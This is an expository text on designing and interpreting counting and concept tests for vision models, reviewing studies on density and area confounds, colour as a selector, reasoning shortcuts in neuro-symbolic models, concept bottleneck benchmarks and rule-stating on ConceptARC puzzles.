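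Density could still explain these errors, because the canvas has a fixed size and gets more crowded as the number of items rises. None of the six conditions holds density constant. The best evidence against density is the Space-Incongruent condition, which packs the items into a smaller area without lowering average accuracy. But that average covers all twelve numbers, so accuracy could have fallen at 74 or 100 items.

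A regression like DeWind's could use the recorded measurements to estimate the separate effects of Size and number. Size is proportional to number in the Baseline images and inversely proportional to it in the Size-Incongruent images, so log Size and log *n* are uncorrelated across the two sets combined. Fu and colleagues instead analysed how accuracy varied with the model, the condition and the category of object. The model had the largest effect (partial ω² = 0.325), compared with 0.005 for the condition and 0.001 for the category. The analysis had no term for number, so it cannot compare the effect of number with that of size or spacing.

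Fu and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to architecture. But InternVL3 scored 77.2% with 8 billion parameters and 15.6% with 1 billion, although both versions use the same type of vision encoder. Their language components differ greatly in size, which fits another finding in the paper, that stronger and weaker models diverge mainly in the language component.

To look for number inside the language components, Fu and colleagues gave each one the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 100. They then found the direction in a middle layer along which the activations varied most. A rank correlation of 1 means the numbers lie in order along this direction, and a high *R*² means their positions follow a logarithmic scale.

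| Model | Counting accuracy | Rank correlation | Logarithmic fit (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-8B | 84.0% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 77.7% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.2% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 71.3% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.2% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| CLIP | 20.4% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| InternVL3-1B | 15.6% | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The four stronger models have the most orderly arrangement of number words. The small InternVL3 also has a fairly orderly one but counts worst of all, so an orderly arrangement is not enough for counting objects.

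Fu and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations throughout the models. The probes could recover number from early layers of the vision encoder, and by the end of the encoder they could do so in both stronger and weaker models. In the last layers of the language component, the stronger models kept this information, while the weaker ones quickly lost it. Fu and colleagues conclude that the weaker models have difficulty mainly in turning visual information into an answer, but they note that probes give only correlational evidence.

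The probes may have relied on total area rather than number. They were trained on images from the Shape-Ablated condition, where every dot has the same area as a Baseline item, so total area is 2,500 pixels times the number of dots. One set of probes received activations averaged over all image patches. If dots raise the activations in the patches they cover, that average rises with the total area covered, and a probe could recover the number from it, much as one can by counting Śluzek's lit pixels. Testing the same probes on images with a fixed total dot area would show whether the early layers encode number or only how much of the canvas the dots cover.

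## Colour in counting tests

Colour can have three roles in a counting image. It can reveal the answer, as when every image of three discs is blue. It can help separate the discs, since a red disc beside a green one is easier to see as two objects than a pair of red ones. It can also select which discs to count, as in "how many discs are red?" A selection question requires a network to find the right discs as well as count them, so a network that counts perfectly can still fail it.

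Colours that separate the discs may also reveal how many there are. If every disc in an image has its own colour, the number of colours equals the number of discs, and a network could count colours without working out where one disc ends and the next begins. Picking each disc's colour at random from four only weakens this link. On images of one to four discs, answers based only on the number of different colours can still be right 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the same two colours in every image of two or more discs would prevent the number of colours from distinguishing those images, while still letting neighbouring discs differ.

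### Counting red discs among blue ones

For the labelling rules that combined number and colour, all the discs in an image had the same colour. Suppose instead that an image contains *R* red discs and *B* blue ones, for a total of *T* = *R* + *B*, and that the correct answer is *R*.

If every image has five blue discs, then *R* = *T* − 5, so a network can score 100% without using colour by counting all the discs and subtracting five. If every image has ten discs in total, then *R* = 10 − *B*, so it can score 100% by counting the blue discs and subtracting the result from ten.

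Varying the red and blue counts independently removes both exact rules, but the total still predicts the answer. If both counts have variance σ², the covariance of *T* and *R* is

Cov(*R* + *B*, *R*) = Var(*R*) + Cov(*B*, *R*) = σ² + 0 = σ²

The variance of *T* is 2σ², so the correlation is

σ² / (σ · √2σ) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

For example, if the images contain one to five discs of each colour and all 25 combinations are equally common, someone who knows only the total can score 36%, compared with 20% for guessing.

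A wider range of blue counts weakens the correlation between the red count and the total. If the two counts are independent and the standard deviation of the blue count is *k* times that of the red count, the correlation is 1/√(1 + *k*²), or 0.45 for *k* = 2 and 0.32 for *k* = 3. The designer could bring it to zero only by putting fewer blue discs in images with more red ones, but the blue count would then predict the answer. If the two counts have equal standard deviations, zero correlation requires a fixed total.

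A correlation of 0.71 doesn't stop the images from separating the rules, because each wrong rule fails on some of them:

| Image | Count the red discs | Total minus five | Ten minus blue | Count all discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 blue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 red, 5 blue | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 red, 7 blue | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 red, 2 blue | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

If some images have five blue discs and others have ten discs in total, neither shortcut works for every image. But a network could still switch between them, subtracting five from the total when there are five blue discs and subtracting the blue count from ten otherwise. The best mixture pairs every red count with every blue count. A network could then count all the discs and subtract the blue ones, but this is a valid method rather than a shortcut because it gives the number of red discs in any image.

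Asking for the number of discs of one colour lets the designer change the correct answer without changing the total area or any disc's position. Repainting a blue disc red raises the number of red discs by one, whereas adding a disc always changes area or spacing. The red area still changes with the answer.

Wrong answers on crossed images can also help to show where a network fails. If it is asked how many discs are red in an image of three red discs and two blue ones, "five" suggests that it ignored colour and "two" that it counted the wrong colour. "Four" could be a miscount or one blue disc taken for red. Asking for the total number of discs in the same image helps to tell these apart. A network that correctly answers "five" to that question can separate and count the discs, so its error about the red ones comes from applying the colour condition.

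### Objects with distinct or shared colours

Most evidence on these roles comes from vision-language models. The studies described here tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the frontier models of 2026 count.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) connected counting errors to the binding problem, which is the problem of keeping track of which colour belongs to which shape in an image with several objects. People who have to respond quickly sometimes get this wrong and report, say, a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle.

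Campbell and colleagues showed GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini 1.5 model images of 1 to 20 objects, and told the models to describe each image and then state the number of objects. In the four conditions, the objects in an image shared both colour and shape, shared only shape, shared only colour, or each had a unique colour and a unique shape. Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and fell sharply from six. Overall, it was highest when every object was unique, lowest when all were alike, and in between in the other two conditions.

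These questions had no colour condition, so the lower accuracy on identical objects can't come from failing to apply one. Campbell and colleagues attribute it to interference between objects with similar representations, which the model fails to separate. The design also allows another explanation, because when every object has its own colour, the number of colours gives the answer. A model that first writes a description can list "a red circle, a green circle" and count the entries. For identical objects, it may write only "several red circles", which gives it no entries to count. Images with two repeated colours would help to distinguish the explanations.

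In another experiment, the same models had to say whether an image contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, accuracy was perfect however many there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The models could therefore find an object by colour alone, but had difficulty when they had to combine colour with shape. This suggests that counting red circles is easier among blue circles than among a mix of red squares and blue circles. However, the search task needed only a yes or no answer, so it didn't test whether the models could count what they found.

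Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025, *Visual symbolic mechanisms*) later traced these errors to failures in a mechanism that models use to track objects by location. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026, *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*) measured how similarly Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents single objects that share a colour, a shape or neither. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the one expected if the model reuses the same codes for colour and shape across objects, and at 0.63 with the one expected if each combination has its own code. When the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to other objects that shared a feature with the target.

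Haputhanthri and colleagues also report that binding errors disappeared after they trained models to write down the coordinates of objects one at a time. In Molmo-7B, which was already trained to do this, they replaced the model's attention for one object with its attention for an object later in the sequence. The model skipped the objects in between and continued from the later one. A model that uses separate codes for colour and shape can therefore avoid the errors of 2024 by handling objects one by one.

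### Several kinds of object and random colours

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, tested selection by shape. Each image had triangles, squares or circles of the same size on a white background. It contained one, two or all three kinds, with 1 to 20 of each, and the model had to count each kind. The test had 200 questions for each number of kinds, and the researchers gave it to eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B.

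Average accuracy across the models was 45% with one kind of shape, 40% with two and 31% with three. Guo and colleagues conclude that models count reliably when there is only one kind, but the best model was exactly right just 60% of the time. Its answers were off by only 4% on average, however.

The fall from 45% to 31% could reflect errors in counting, in separating the shapes or in telling the kinds apart. Images with three kinds also contain more objects. One example in the paper has 7 triangles, 15 circles and 10 squares, 32 in all, while an image with one kind never has more than 20. The existing answers could help to identify the cause. If a model's three numbers add up to the true total but are individually wrong, it probably separated the objects and assigned some to the wrong kind.

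Guo and colleagues also told models to count one kind of shape at a time, and reported that Qwen 2.5's score fell from 60% to 35%. But the 60% is the score for images with only one kind of shape, where this instruction doesn't change the task, so the two scores may come from different sets of images.

In a separate test, the shapes had random colours, which the questions didn't mention. GPT-4o and GLM 4.5v became more accurate, while Ernie 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 became substantially less accurate. GPT-4o's gain fits the results from Campbell and colleagues, who tested the same model. The losses for Ernie 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 show that varied colours don't help every model to separate objects. The models didn't have to select shapes by colour, so those losses must come from recognising, separating or counting the shapes.

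*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared images of one to ten black dots with images of one to ten multicoloured polygons, using 2,000 test images of each type.

| Model | Black dots | Multicoloured polygons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 70.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1% | 33.3% |

The polygon and dot sets differ in more than colour. The polygons had three to six sides and a radius of 8 pixels, while the dots had a radius of 4 pixels. The program drew each dot in its own grid cell but placed the polygons at random. LLaVA may have done better on polygons because they were larger, and Qwen2.5-VL may have done worse because of their shapes. The program picked a random colour for each polygon, so the number of colours nearly always matched the number of polygons, but Qwen2.5-VL still scored lower on polygons than on dots. Adding sets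 of black polygons and coloured dots would separate the effect of colour from that of shape.

### When the question names a colour

A counting question can mention colour without requiring the model to pick out objects by colour. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, started with images of up to 50 black circles on white. They kept the positions and changed one property at a time, such as the colour or texture of the objects or background. They asked the models to count either "distinct objects" or something more specific, such as "blue color objects". When all the objects are blue, both questions have the same answer.

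The table gives the average relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the true number. One of the seven colour versions had multicoloured objects.

| Model | Six single colours, colour named | Multicoloured, colour named | All seven versions, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| InternVL3 9B | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
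| Kimi-VL | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Both the image and the question changed in the tests with multicoloured objects, so the larger errors may come from the wording as well as from a failure to separate or count the objects. The question asked for "multicolor color objects", which could mean a mixture of differently coloured objects or objects that each have several colours. With the plain question, the larger Qwen model and InternVL3 had an average error of 0.10 across all seven versions, no higher than their error for single colours when the question named the colour. The wording therefore probably caused much of the difficulty for these two models. The averages don't suggest the same for the smaller Qwen model or Kimi-VL.

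Naming the objects' colour in the question reduced counting error on textured backgrounds. The smaller Qwen model's average relative error fell from 0.64 to 0.21 when the question specified white objects, and Kimi-VL's fell from 0.45 to 0.10. Some backgrounds had dots or bubbles, and Sengupta and colleagues report that models counted the bubbles as objects. The colour identified which objects to count, so the plain question's higher error came at least partly from uncertainty about this.

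With either question, counting was still less accurate for large numbers of objects. On the images with different object colours, relative error averaged over the questions was 0.04–0.08 for fewer than 10 objects and 0.14–0.40 for 40 to 50. Most of these images had a single colour, so a failure to apply a colour condition can't explain the rise. Crowded objects become harder to separate and to count as their number grows, and the two effects can't be told apart from the error alone.

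### Magenta circles among red circles

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, ran the clearest of these tests of colour as a selector. They placed one to nine identical objects on a black nine-by-nine grid and asked seven models how many there were, in a question that named their colour and shape. Average accuracy ranged from 20.5% for CLIP to 74.9% for PaliGemma 2, compared with 11% for guessing. When all the objects were the same colour, which colour it was made little difference. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 to 3 points across the six colours.

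Alghisi and colleagues then added one, five or nine objects of another kind to the images of large magenta circles. The question was still "How many magenta circles are there?"

| Added objects | Difference from the magenta circles | Average accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.2% | |
| Small red stars | Colour, shape and size | 45.2% | −14.0 |
| Large red stars | Colour and shape | 43.4% | −15.9 |
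| Large magenta stars | Shape | 40.0% | −19.3 |
| Large red circles | Colour | 36.1% | −23.1 |

The red circles differ from the targets only in colour, so a model has to use colour to exclude them. This can't explain the whole 23-point loss, because small red stars differ from the targets in every respect and still cause a 14-point loss. Extra objects of any kind therefore seem to disrupt counting.

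Comparing the rows gives a better estimate. Replacing the large red stars with large red circles removes the difference in shape and lowers the score by another 7 points. Replacing the red stars with large magenta stars removes the difference in colour and lowers the score by another 3. The models therefore seem to have relied more on shape than on colour to exclude the added objects. This result may depend on the choice of colours, since magenta is red mixed with blue. Green circles might have been easier to exclude.

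Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With red circles added, CoCa fell from 58.7% to 9.8%, while InternVL3 lost only 2.2 points. InternVL3 did better with added stars than without them. Qwen2-VL lost slightly more with small red stars than with red circles, so similarity to the target doesn't explain its errors.

A breakdown of the wrong answers would only partly show how many came from counting the red circles as well, because the question listed the possible answers and the correct ones only went up to nine. With nine red circles added, the total is always at least ten, so a model that counted everything would have had to choose a different number. Letting the model answer with any number would avoid this problem.

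### Where the answer goes wrong inside the model

Alghisi and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors in the five models that generate text. They trained linear probes to predict the number of objects from the activations for the input's final token. At the last layer, the probes were almost perfectly accurate, while LLaVA-OneVision's own answers were about 30 points worse. They concluded that the main source of the errors was the output layer, which turns the last activations into words.

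Che and colleagues object that probes on such simple images can exceed 99% accuracy before the language model has processed the input. High probe accuracy at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has counted. The probes may also have relied on total area, like those that Fu and colleagues trained.

Retraining is stronger evidence that the output layer contributed to the errors. Alghisi and colleagues retrained only that layer, using white shapes and coloured plus signs, and tested the models on the original 24 combinations of colour and shape. Average accuracy rose by 17 points to 78%. After retraining on photographs, accuracy on photographs rose by 4 points to 62%. But the probes and the synthetic retraining used images without added objects, so they don't show where a model goes wrong when it has to select objects by colour.

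Che and colleagues used a causal test instead. They ran Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of images with different numbers of black dots and copied activations from one run into the other to see whether the answer changed. Copying the activations for the image had the largest effect up to about layer 15 of 28, but by layer 23 copying those for the last token of the prompt had the largest effect. The number therefore seems to pass from the image to the text between these layers. As with the probes, however, the information could have been about total area rather than number.

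They also identified the parts of the model's attention mechanism that mattered most for different tasks. The parts used for recognising colour overlapped little with those used for counting. Answering "How many discs are red?" would require information about both colour and number, but the copying experiment used only black dots. Repeating the experiment on two images that differ only in the colour of one disc would directly test whether the model selects discs by colour, because the total number of discs and their total area would stay the same while the correct answer changed.

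## Correct answers reached through unintended concepts

When a model answers "three", the answer alone doesn't show whether it counted the red discs or reached that number in some other way. Some tests therefore also require the model to report which concepts it found in the image, such as "red" and "three discs", or to state the rule it followed.

### From image to concepts to label

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes concept bottleneck models, which classify an image in two stages. First, for each named concept *k*, a detector *g*ₖ(*x*) estimates the probability that the concept is present in image *x*. Then a function *h* computes the label from these estimates. For the labelling rule "three and red", one detector would detect three discs and another would detect red, and *h* would output "positive" only if both were present. A person can inspect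 the estimates, correct one and see how the label changes.

A concept bottleneck model learns *h* from examples, whereas the designer of a neuro-symbolic model supplies *h* as a fixed logical rule. A neuro-symbolic model's training images usually have labels but no concept annotations, so any concept detectors that produce the right labels can satisfy the training objective. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when wrong concepts produce right labels, which they call a reasoning shortcut.

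One example is a driving rule that requires a car to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that outputs "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian still correctly outputs "stop". The mistake becomes dangerous if the rule changes. For example, if an ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency, the same model would let it drive at a pedestrian.

Moving the objects was enough to expose the shortcut in the star-and-moon images, but it would not expose this one. The correct answer is "stop" for both pedestrians and traffic lights, so the model is right on every image as long as the rule stays the same.

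### Two misread digits

Errors can cancel out, as in this invented example. Each image contains two handwritten digits, and the label is their sum. The model reads each digit separately, always reads the same digit the same way, and adds the two readings. It reads every 3 as a 4 and every 6 as a 5, so for an image of a 3 and a 6 it still outputs the correct sum, 9.

| Image | Used in | Correct label | Model's readings | Model's answer |
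|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | training | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | training | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 6 | training | 9 | 4 and 5 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | test | 4 | 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 3 and 3 | test | 6 | 4 and 4 | 8 |

The first two training labels force the model to read 1 and 2 correctly. The third only requires the readings of 3 and 6 to add up to 9, so ten pairs of readings fit, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). Adding one training image of two 3s, labelled 6, would leave only the correct pair.

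Correcting a single concept would also expose the problem. If a person looks at the image of 3 and 6 and corrects the model's 4 to a 3, the answer changes from 9 to 8. A correction that makes a right answer wrong shows that the model's errors had been cancelling out.

Training on every combination doesn't always prevent this. In the exclusive-or version of the disc images (odd or red, but not both), a model that swaps odd with even and red with green still gets every label right.

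The rsbench benchmark from Bortolotti and colleagues includes a program that counts the readings compatible with a training set before anyone trains a model. The table gives these counts, which include the intended reading, for three yes-or-no concepts.

| Labelling rule | All combinations in training | One positive image | One negative image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are present ("and") | 6 | 48 | 336 |
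| An odd number are present ("exclusive or") | 24 | 192 | 192 |

A reader can reproduce these figures by hand. A model might read each of the three concepts correctly, reverse it, always answer yes or always answer no. It might also mix up which concept is which, and three concepts can be ordered in six ways, so there are 4³ × 6 = 384 possible readings. If training includes every combination of concepts, six readings fit the "and" rule, one for each ordering. The exclusive-or rule allows 24, because reversing any two of the three concepts doesn't change the label. If the model reads each concept from its own part of the image, it can't mix up the concepts, and the counts fall to one and four. Each count includes the correct reading, so the "and" rule has no shortcuts left and the exclusive-or rule has three.

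### Scoring concepts separately from labels

Bortolotti and colleagues score labels and concepts separately with F1, which combines the share of a model's reports of a class that are right with the share of that class's cases that it finds. They average F1 over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. They also measure concept collapse, the share of concept values that a model never reports. For example, a model that calls both pedestrians and red lights "red light" has some collapse. A low collapse score doesn't mean that the concepts are right, because a model that swaps pedestrians and red lights has no collapse but is wrong about both.

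The researchers tested five systems on three tasks. In the first, the systems added pairs of digits, after training on pairs that were either both even or both odd. In the second, they judged patterns of coloured shapes, and in the third they chose driving actions for computer-generated traffic scenes. Each cell gives the F1 score for labels, then the score for concepts.

| System | Digit sums | Coloured shapes | Traffic scenes |
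|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (neuro-symbolic) | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (neuro-symbolic) | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

DeepProbLog's concept score of 0.06 on digit sums is no better than the score of about 0.1 expected from guessing among ten digits. But a model that guessed the digits couldn't get the sums right, so DeepProbLog must have misread them systematically. Its collapse score of 0.61 means it used only about four of the ten digits.

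In the coloured-shape task, a model can report colours as shapes and shapes as colours without losing accuracy, because the labels depend only on whether objects match or differ in each attribute, and the rule treats the two attributes alike. The model can also rename the three colours and the three shapes in any way. This gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 readings that all produce the same labels. Repainting one object would distinguish some of these readings, because a model that had swapped the attributes would report a different shape.

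The plain network and the one using CLIP don't output concepts, so the researchers extracted them with concept vectors. They warn that this can add noise, so the low concept scores for these two systems are weaker evidence. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept scores on all three tasks, but it received concept annotations in training: 100 examples for the digits, 20 for the shapes and about 700 for the traffic scenes.

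For the traffic scenes, the researchers also changed the rule to allow an ambulance through red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, as expected if it had confused concepts that the old rule treated alike. The plain network's score fell from 0.93 to 0.47, but it has no separate rule to replace, so misread concepts may not be the cause.

### Benchmarks with adjustable concepts

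Photographs are a poor basis for such scores because their concept annotations are often unreliable. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models and found that 72 used CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) reports that the dataset's usual version replaces individual annotations with a majority vote for each species, so a photograph can have an annotation for a tail that isn't visible. The vote also gives every species a fixed list of concepts, so a network could recognise the species first and then infer its concepts, which is the reverse of what the test assumes.

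Skirzyński and colleagues instead generate their data with a program. In one task, a model sorts robots into two types by nine body parts, each with two forms. Feet come in ten subtypes and hands in six, so there are 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 robots, which the program draws in 71 colour schemes. The designer chooses which parts determine the type, how often each robot appears and whether to leave a kind of foot out of training. The program can also supply the true concepts in a table instead of an image. A model that does well with the table but badly with the images has trouble detecting the concepts.

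The other task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. If a model gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject 24% of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). Concept errors are much less likely to change the answer on invalid boards. Swapping two different digits within a column of a valid board breaks two rows, and sometimes two blocks as well. A model that detects only one broken row still gives the right answer, with up to three of its concepts wrong. Accuracy on invalid boards is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are right.

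The ConceptShapes generator from Opsahl and Antun lets a designer control how closely colour follows the class. Each image shows two shapes, and the class is the pair, such as "triangle and rectangle". The images also have five or nine yes-or-no concepts, which include the colours of the shapes, their outlines and the background. For each class, the generator gives some of these concepts a probability *s* of being present and the others 1 − *s*. The concepts are independent of the class at *s* = 0.5 and determined by it at *s* = 1.

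The pair of shapes defines the class, not these concepts. In the terms used for the disc images, colour is an irrelevant attribute at *s* = 0.5 and a confounding attribute above it. A concept bottleneck model that used only colours, outlines and backgrounds could still do well. At *s* = 0.98, all nine concepts take their usual values in 83% of images (0.98⁹), so if every class has its own pattern, the concepts alone allow at least 83% accuracy. Opsahl and Antun include a baseline of this kind, a simple classifier given only the true concepts.

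Another measure is the number of images with at least one concept error, at least two, and so on. On CUB-200, about half the images had 15 or more errors out of 112, which is no better than guessing. On ConceptShapes, the models learned the concepts properly.

Even when a model reports the correct concepts, they may not explain the label it predicts. Opsahl and Antun made tiny changes to images that changed a concept bottleneck model's predicted class but left its reported concepts the same. This worked for 57% of CUB-200 images and for 27–36% of images in two ConceptShapes datasets. It probably works because each concept is reported only as "present" or "absent", while the stage that predicts the class receives graded values and can respond to smaller differences.

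### Rules stated for grid puzzles

A test can require the solver to infer a rule instead of a concept. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set built around 16 concepts, such as "above and below", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task.

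In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 test grids to three models from 2025, which could run Python code, and asked each model for a grid and a rule. The researchers judged a rule intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and wrong if it didn't fit them. The last column combines the results for correct and incorrect grids.

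| Model and input | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Unintended rule, among correct grids | Wrong rule, among correct grids | Intended rule, among all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40% |
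| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 24% |

With text input, o3 produced far more correct grids than Claude but stated the intended rule no more often. With images, all three models (o3, Claude and Gemini) stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid. Compared with the stated rules, grid accuracy therefore overstates how well o3 and Gemini found the concepts in text, and understates how well all three models found them in images.

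Many of the failures with images were perceptual. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, and Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49–77% of the answers they could assess. When o3 could run code to analyse the image, its accuracy rose from 5.6% to 29.2%. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a gap between text and images in older models too, with the version of GPT-4 that accepts images doing substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

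In an earlier study, people saw the puzzles as images and produced correct grids 73% of the time. About 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 27% of o3's when it was given the puzzles as text. For another 19% of the human grids that were correct, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. The comparison therefore assumes that the unclassified rules resembled the classified ones.

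### Numbers that stand for colours

Text input adds an attribute that the puzzles' designers did not intend solvers to use. It represents each colour by a digit from 0 to 9, and digits have an order and can be odd or even. In one task, the solver should have identified a colour by its position, but o3's rule selected the "largest" colour because the relevant colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations. Another task was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size and then by colour number and removed the first two, which fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong test grid.

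Such coincidences arise easily. Suppose each demonstration uses a different pair of colours and the designer ignores their numbers. With two demonstrations, the colour that matters will have the higher number in both, or the lower number in both, half the time. The chance is a quarter with three demonstrations and an eighth with four. As in the maze experiments, these colours have properties that come only from the way a computer encodes them.

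Beger and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.2, with symbols such as "?" and "&" in place of the digits. Over two runs, its accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. Symbols may also be harder to process for unrelated reasons, so the drop doesn't show that the model was using numerical order. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, since it would keep the digits but remove most accidental patterns in their order.

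### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A model could use one rule to produce a grid and describe a different one. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each described rule with the accompanying grid, and the two agreed in 92–98% of the cases they could assess. This rules out many careless descriptions, but when the intended rule and an unintended one produce the same correct grid, the comparison can't establish which one the model used.

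Errors are more informative than correct answers about which rule a model used. Few rules would produce the same wrong grid as sorting objects by size and colour number. When a model outputs that rule and then that grid, the match is hard to explain unless the model used that rule or one very close to it.

A rule stated in a single run may also be unrepresentative. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 test grids, the rule fell into the same category in all three runs only 54–56% of the time. The annotators' judgements varied too, with pairs agreeing on about 85% of the rules.

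In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) avoid some of this uncertainty by asking the model for the rule as a Python program, which they can run on new grids. They also ask it to recognise valid examples, create one, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output grid. Five models from 2026 solved 63–89% of the standard test grids in ARC's public training set but passed all five additional tests on only 21–58% of tasks. The models passed all five on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles.

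The paper reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. Most of this disagreement follows from the definitions, because a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. The two could still agree sometimes because a program counted as correct if it passed the original examples, even if it failed on others. It would be more useful to know how often models with a correct program gave wrong answers elsewhere. Each test also began in a fresh context, so the model couldn't see its earlier program and may have inferred a different rule the second time.

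### What a second test grid would add

A second test grid helps only if the intended and unintended rules give different answers on it. If they differ on a proportion *d* of possible test grids, the unintended rule passes *k* independently chosen grids with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. In one ConceptARC task, only two outputs were plausible, and o3's unintended rule would give the right one about half the time. It would therefore pass two grids about 25% of the time and ten grids about 0.1% of the time.

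More test grids of the same kind may not expose an unintended rule. In one task, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead chose the sparsest colour, the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule also works on the task's other test grids, so *d* is zero for them. To detect it, the designer would have to draw a stack in which the bottom shape is not the sparsest.

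*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,600 new tasks with three demonstrations and ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. If it had either applied the right rule to every grid in a task or solved none of them, both figures would have been 63%. If it had been equally likely to solve any grid, whatever the task, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks. The model therefore did much better on some tasks than others, but it often solved only some of a task's grids.

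This pattern could come from an unintended rule or from mistakes in applying the right one. A model that has learned the right rule but has a 10% chance of getting each grid wrong will solve all ten grids only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and found that it solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks when given three examples per task, and in 58% when given 24. The extra examples rule out more unintended rules, but they also give the network more practice, so we can't tell from the gain how much each cause contributed.

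A stated rule can help the designer choose the second grid. For the stack of shapes, Claude's rule and the intended one give different answers if the bottom shape is solid and a shape above it is sparse. If Claude chose the sparse shape, it would be following its stated rule. If it chose the bottom shape, it probably hadn't used the rule it first described. A grid with some other error would suggest that Claude had trouble applying the rule.

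## Controls for confounding attributes

A designer who generates the images can rule out many shortcuts before training and check for others afterwards. The designer starts with the labelling rule because every later control depends on it.

### The labelling rule and the attribute-only baselines

Writing the labelling rule as a program determines which answers count as errors. It also forces the designer to resolve ambiguous wording, such as whether "a small cube and sphere" requires the sphere to be small.

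The network is not given the written rule, so writing it down does nothing to prevent a shortcut. The training images also have to test every condition in the rule. If the rule requires a sphere and a small cube, some negative images should show a sphere with a large cube. Otherwise "a sphere and any cube" fits the labels just as well.

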